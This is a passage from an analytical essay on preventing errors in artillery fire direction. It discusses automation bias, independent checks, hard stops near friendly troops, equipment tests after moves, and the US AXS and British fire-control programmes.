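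Plotting the target on a map can reveal a point in the wrong valley or on the wrong side of a river. According to the U.S. Army and Marine Corps, a crew can also use the same map to mark areas where fire is restricted. Skitka's students stopped favouring the computer when they saw both sources side by side, which is a reason to put the map next to the solution. But many of the medical students opened the right page and still missed the danger. An officer would probably notice more if he had to name the landmark nearest the target and compare it with the observer's description. This check might take ten seconds.

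### A hard stop near friendly troops

Software can measure the distance from the target to every known friendly position almost instantly and block the mission if one is too close. At Kandahar the distance between the target and the man requesting the strike was zero. It can also block a target outside the permitted area.

The stop depends on a complete and current list of positions. In Vietnam, the people directing the camp's fire did not know where the friendly mortar unit was, and the databases consulted before the Belgrade bombing had the embassy's old address. The software should also test where the computed settings would send the shell, because a shell that falls short from a wrong charge can kill people even if its intended target was permitted.

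Soldiers under attack sometimes need fire very close to their own position, so crews must be able to override the stop. If they override it on 100 correct missions for every mistaken one, they will probably override it on the mistaken one too. A designer could use two distances. At the wider one, the map would only show a warning. At the narrower one, the mission would stop until a second person had asked the observer where his own troops were. The commander in Vietnam fired despite a refusal and a no-fire zone, so a stop that one person can cancel offers little protection against that person's mistakes.

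### Starting again from the request

A second person can work out the solution from the original request without seeing the first answer. This catches misheard digits, typing slips and leftover settings, but not a mistake by the observer.

In American artillery, the battalion's fire direction centre could compute a second firing solution independently. It already listens to all the radio networks used for fire missions and can back up the batteries' own centres, according to the U.S. Army's *FM 6-30*. It could take the request directly from the observer's transmission and use a computer that its own staff had set up. If the battery needed 40 seconds to compute a solution and the battalion needed 55, the guns would wait an extra 15 seconds for the comparison. The two centres would have to agree beforehand how large a difference to ignore, because they might be using different weather data.

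The case for independent checks rests mainly on reliability theory, because Westbrook's observers saw too few of them to judge how well they work. Each check also needs another trained person and another computer, so a battalion might reserve them for a random sample of missions and for missions near friendly troops.

The firing unit can also tell the observer where it is about to fire. Harel calls this "impact validation" and writes that safety guidelines included it from 1993, after the Tze'elim B accident in Israel. It takes one radio exchange and works best if the unit describes the place instead of repeating the coordinates.

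A rough estimate takes even less effort. While the operator types, the officer looks at the map and writes down something like "south-east, 8 km" before reading the computer's answer. He can expect to catch a reversed direction or a target several kilometres out of place, but not an error of 80 m.

In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft survey, participants also committed to an answer before seeing the computer's advice, and the cadets seldom switched to a wrong one. The survey had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show that committing early helped. Nobody appears to have tested early commitment in a fire direction centre, but it takes so little time that an army could adopt it while testing it.

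### Testing the equipment after a move or restart

The controller at Kandahar had just restarted his receiver, the Iranian missile crew had recently moved its vehicle, and the AirAsia X captain had just entered his aircraft's starting position. In each case, somebody could have found the error by checking the equipment against an outside reference. Investigators can always find a missed check after an accident, but these cases at least suggest checking after equipment is restarted or moved, or after someone enters a starting position.

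After a move or restart, a crew can compare the direction on its display with the known direction of a landmark and check its position, including the hemisphere, against a separate receiver. It can also run a sample mission that someone elsewhere has already solved for that location. The soldiers should read the figures aloud, because the AirAsia X pilots both said "check" without comparing their figures.

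The full test might take two minutes, which is long for a battery that moves often. A crew can set up an M777A2 howitzer in under three minutes and leave in two or three, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Tests M777A2 Howitzers With New Digital Fire Control*. A shorter test, with one compass bearing and the position read aloud, might take 20 seconds, and someone who isn't busy preparing the gun could do it.

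### Watching the first shell and keeping a record

Firing a first shell and watching where it lands is the only check that tests the whole chain, from the observer's map to the gunner's sight. It takes time and gives away surprise, and it is acceptable only where a miss would be harmless. Drones now make this check possible on more missions. In a November 2025 exercise, a drone watched the target and assessed the damage, according to the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025).

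Correcting a miss can leave its cause, such as a wrong hemisphere setting, in place, and automation could make this worse. In *BAE Systems launches indirect fire control system based on Ukraine lessons* (Rozouvan, 2026), a BAE research director describes drones with AI that send the guns the distance in metres by which they are off target. If a computer made these corrections automatically, the crew might never learn that every mission began with the same miss.

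Units should therefore record the first miss before correcting it, and study the small misses together. Suppose that weather and other ordinary causes scatter first shells sideways with a standard deviation of 100 m. A single miss of 80 m could easily be due to chance. But the average of 25 missions has a standard error of 20 m (100/√25), so a steady shift of 80 m would stand out. A unit near Sydney with the northern setting would always miss to the left, whichever way its guns faced, whereas the effect of a steady wind would change with the direction of fire. Keeping the record might take a clerk a few minutes a day. The unit would find the error only after the first 25 missions, but in time to correct it for the next several hundred.

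### A wrong hemisphere and a backwards correction

The unit near Sydney has set its whole computer to the northern hemisphere and misses by about 80 m at 16 km. Another crew points its guns by compass and applies a 10-degree magnetic correction in the wrong direction. This leaves the barrels 20 degrees off, so a shell fired 10 km lands about 3.5 km from the target.

| Check | Wrong hemisphere | Backwards correction at the guns |
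|---|---|---|
| No silent defaults | Only if nobody chose the setting | No |
| Hemisphere and datum shown | Yes, if someone reads them | No |
| Unit and target plotted on a map | Yes, because the unit appears off Russia | No |
| Hard stop | Only if the boundaries were entered separately with the right hemisphere | Only if it uses the barrel's true direction |
| Second person starts from the request | Only if he sets up his own computer correctly | No |
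| Rough estimate first | No | Only if someone compares it with the barrel |
| Known-point test | Yes, if it covers the hemisphere | Yes |
| First shell observed | Probably not | Yes, after a 3.5 km miss |

Rechecking the solution can't reveal the backwards correction, so an army that improved only its software could still miss this error unless the gun measured and reported its own direction.

If the observer makes the magnetic mistake, a known-point test at the guns will not catch it. A 20-degree error in his direction to a target 2 km away puts the plotted point about 700 m off. Comparing that point with his description of the ground might reveal the error.

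### Training and responsibility

Instructors can plant wrong solutions in training so that crews learn what errors look like. Hawley found that Patriot operators had never been taught this. Explaining automation bias to Skitka's participants did not help them notice events the computer did not flag, so planted errors should include missing warnings and leftover settings as well as wrong answers.

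Instructors can safely plant errors in a simulator. *Elbit Systems UK artillery simulators in use by British Army* (Ebbutt, 2026) reports that the army has received 12 simulators for its 105 mm light gun and 12 for mortars. Crews have completed more than 3,000 hours and 19,000 rounds of simulated training with the company's systems, according to *British Army Fires 19,000 Simulated Artillery Rounds* (Halldale Group, 2026). If instructors had planted an error in one round out of 200, they would have about 95 results, enough to measure a true catch rate of 90 per cent to within about six percentage points. Crews might still check more carefully in a simulator than in the field, so the army would also need to plant some errors in ordinary exercises, with safeguards against firing the affected rounds.

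Practice without the computer gives an officer the sense of distance and direction he needs for a rough estimate. The U.S. Army's artillery school taught manual methods less for about a decade, then emphasized them again in 2019 because of the threat of cyberattacks. In *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019), an instructor says that soldiers who don't understand the chart don't really understand what the automated system is doing. This is plausible, but it is a teacher's opinion, not a measurement of how many errors his students catch. Manual practice also takes up course time, and the counts from 1944 show that people working by hand make plenty of errors too.

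Each check should also have one named person responsible for it. On Salisbury Plain, the inquiry could not establish who had been in charge of safety, and it later warned that extra layers of checking made crews complacent. In the monitoring experiments, partners who expected individual feedback checked about as well as people working alone. Naming someone is easy, but that person also needs time to do the check and credit for finding errors. Someone who only gets blamed for failures has a reason to hide near misses.

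### The Artillery Execution Suite

The U.S. Army could build many of these checks into AXS, which its developers are still changing. The Army has so far published much more about the program's speed than about its errors.

In May 2025, AXS sent its first complete mission to a rocket launcher, but the launcher did not fire a live rocket. Soldiers also looked for problems in the screen design, according to the U.S. Army. The first live howitzer shot followed in September. Officials described that exercise as validating the system without stressing it, according to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025). The 4th Infantry Division used AXS for one target and AFATDS for another, so the shots could not show whether the two programs would agree on the same mission. An earlier test of an AFATDS update deliberately pushed the software to its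 limits, according to the U.S. Army's *Ft. Sill Artillery Soldiers test updates to advanced high-tech targeting systems*.

During the dry runs in September, users lost more than two hours to a problem with how AFATDS counts days. A visible failure like this is less dangerous than a believable wrong answer, and the same applies to the early limits of AXS. In November an artillery battalion commander expected a release due at the end of the month to handle every mission his unit needed. In December the software still could not calculate them all, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The division's commander, Major General Ellis, said the code had not been due until January.

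"We didn't want the perfect product," Ellis told Defense News in an interview published by Army Times. He said his soldiers were now helping to improve it. Fielding an imperfect product and improving it with soldiers' help is a good way to design a screen, but it is riskier for the calculations underneath, since a soldier can tell at once that a button is in the wrong place but not that a shell will land 200 m off. AXS's developers deliver new capabilities every three months and use automated tests, according to the U.S. Army's account of its Armaments Center. Each release is a reason to repeat the sample missions at the guns.

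The Armaments Center is also developing a new ballistics library as an alternative to the one NATO uses. Before dropping the old library, the Army could run thousands of recorded missions through both and investigate every disagreement. This would need no extra soldiers and could expose errors in either library. It would not expose input errors, such as a wrong hemisphere or old weather data, because both libraries would receive the same inputs. In December 2025, detailed weather data for the cannons still came from a system more than 15 years old.

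A photograph in Brandon's *Ivy Sting 4* (2026) shows AFATDS still in use beside AXS at a live-fire exercise in February 2026. But Ellis said he would take no older systems to the division's large exercise in July, which would have ruled out comparing the programs there. After that exercise, officials reported successes and some challenges and said they were preparing to field the wider command system more broadly (*Army Readies To Scale NGC2, Details Successes, Challenges From Largest Experiment*, Defense Daily, 2026). The Army does not appear to have published how often AXS computes a wrong solution or how often crews notice one.

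The exercises could also test the people who approve targets. In November 2025, the division trained an AI model to recognise wrecked vehicles on the range as tanks, and each identification generated a fire mission. Placing a vehicle that nobody should attack among the wrecks would have shown whether the people approving targets were still checking the model's identifications.

Outside testers are more likely to question the developers' assumptions, but they may be less available than before. The Armaments Center's mortar team now runs its own tests of whether its software works with other systems, which an outside agency used to do. This saves time and money, but it removes an outside check on data exchange, where a datum or hemisphere can easily get lost. The Pentagon's independent testing office has lost more than half its staff and planned to test 152 programmes instead of 251, according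 to POGO's *Pentagon cuts to DOT&E could endanger troops*.

### The British upgrade

The British Army's current system, FC BISA, entered service with the Royal Artillery in 2008. It can transfer a target almost instantly, but a safety officer must verify the information before anyone fires, according to *Upgraded digital sensor-to-shooter system allows allied nations to share tactical information*, a page by DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's equipment agency. The page does not specify what the officer compares the information with. An officer who sees only the figures on the screen can confirm that they look reasonable, but cannot tell whether they are correct.

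In June 2026, BAE Systems launched a new fire control system. *BAE Systems roll out a digital upgrade for indirect fires* (Hill, 2026) describes it as aimed at the British military. The company wants to cut the time data takes to travel from sensor to gun from minutes to seconds. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems’ new digital fires system to be ready for demonstration* (2026) reports that the company was still writing and testing the software in June and planned a demonstration for customers at the end of the year. The launch announcement in EDR Magazine, *BAE Systems launches new digital fires capability at EUROSATORY*, promises speed and accuracy but does not mention how the system will check its data.

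The new system keeps fire control and pointing equipment on the gun, so the gun could compare its actual direction with the one it received. This check might catch the backwards correction that the fire direction centre can't detect. The Ministry of Defence plans to keep FC BISA until 2035, according to Defence Online's *FC BISA In Service Support Contract*. If the ministry buys the new system before then, it could run both on the same missions for several years.

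### When fire is urgent

Artillery officers can reasonably object that checks also get people killed. Soldiers under attack may die while a fire direction centre compares figures, and the gun crew is also in danger. The U.S. Army concluded from the war in Ukraine that forces must move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire. "Every second that we can shave off the kill chain reduces risk," the 4th Infantry Division's artillery commander told Breaking Defense, referring to the steps between finding a target and hitting it.

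A check that delays every mission does more good than harm only if:

chance of a wrong solution × share of wrong solutions caught × harm from a wrong shot > harm from the delay

Suppose, using invented rates, that one solution in 1,000 is wrong and a check catches half of these errors. The check is worthwhile only if a wrong shot does more than 2,000 times as much harm as the delay. That may be true of a ten-second pause before firing near a town, but perhaps not of a two-minute pause while the enemy is overrunning a position. If one solution in 50 is wrong just after a restart, the wrong shot has to do only more than 100 times as much harm. This calculation supports putting slow checks where errors are most likely and most harmful, instead of using them on every mission.

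Many of the checks cause no delay during a mission. A crew tests its direction and hemisphere before the request arrives, and the officer makes his estimate while the operator types. Faster software also leaves more time for checking. An officer in the 4th Infantry Division told The Washington Times that decisions to strike, which once took as long as 20 minutes, now take seconds. A check that added 15 seconds would use very little of the time saved, but it would matter more to a unit that can already fire within 59 seconds, because it would add about a quarter to that time.

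On the most urgent missions, a second person could finish his calculation while the crew loads, and the gun would fire unless he called a stop. This would remove most of the delay, but the gun would also fire if his radio failed. A commander should decide beforehand when that risk is acceptable and tell everyone whether silence means fire or wait.

Requests for fire close to friendly troops are often the most urgent, and a mistake in answering one is especially likely to kill the people who asked for help. The automatic comparison with the troops' position is therefore worth keeping even when a crew skips almost every other check. Commanders should also write down which other checks crews may skip and when, so that a tired detachment does not decide for itself, as gunners on Salisbury Plain did to save time.
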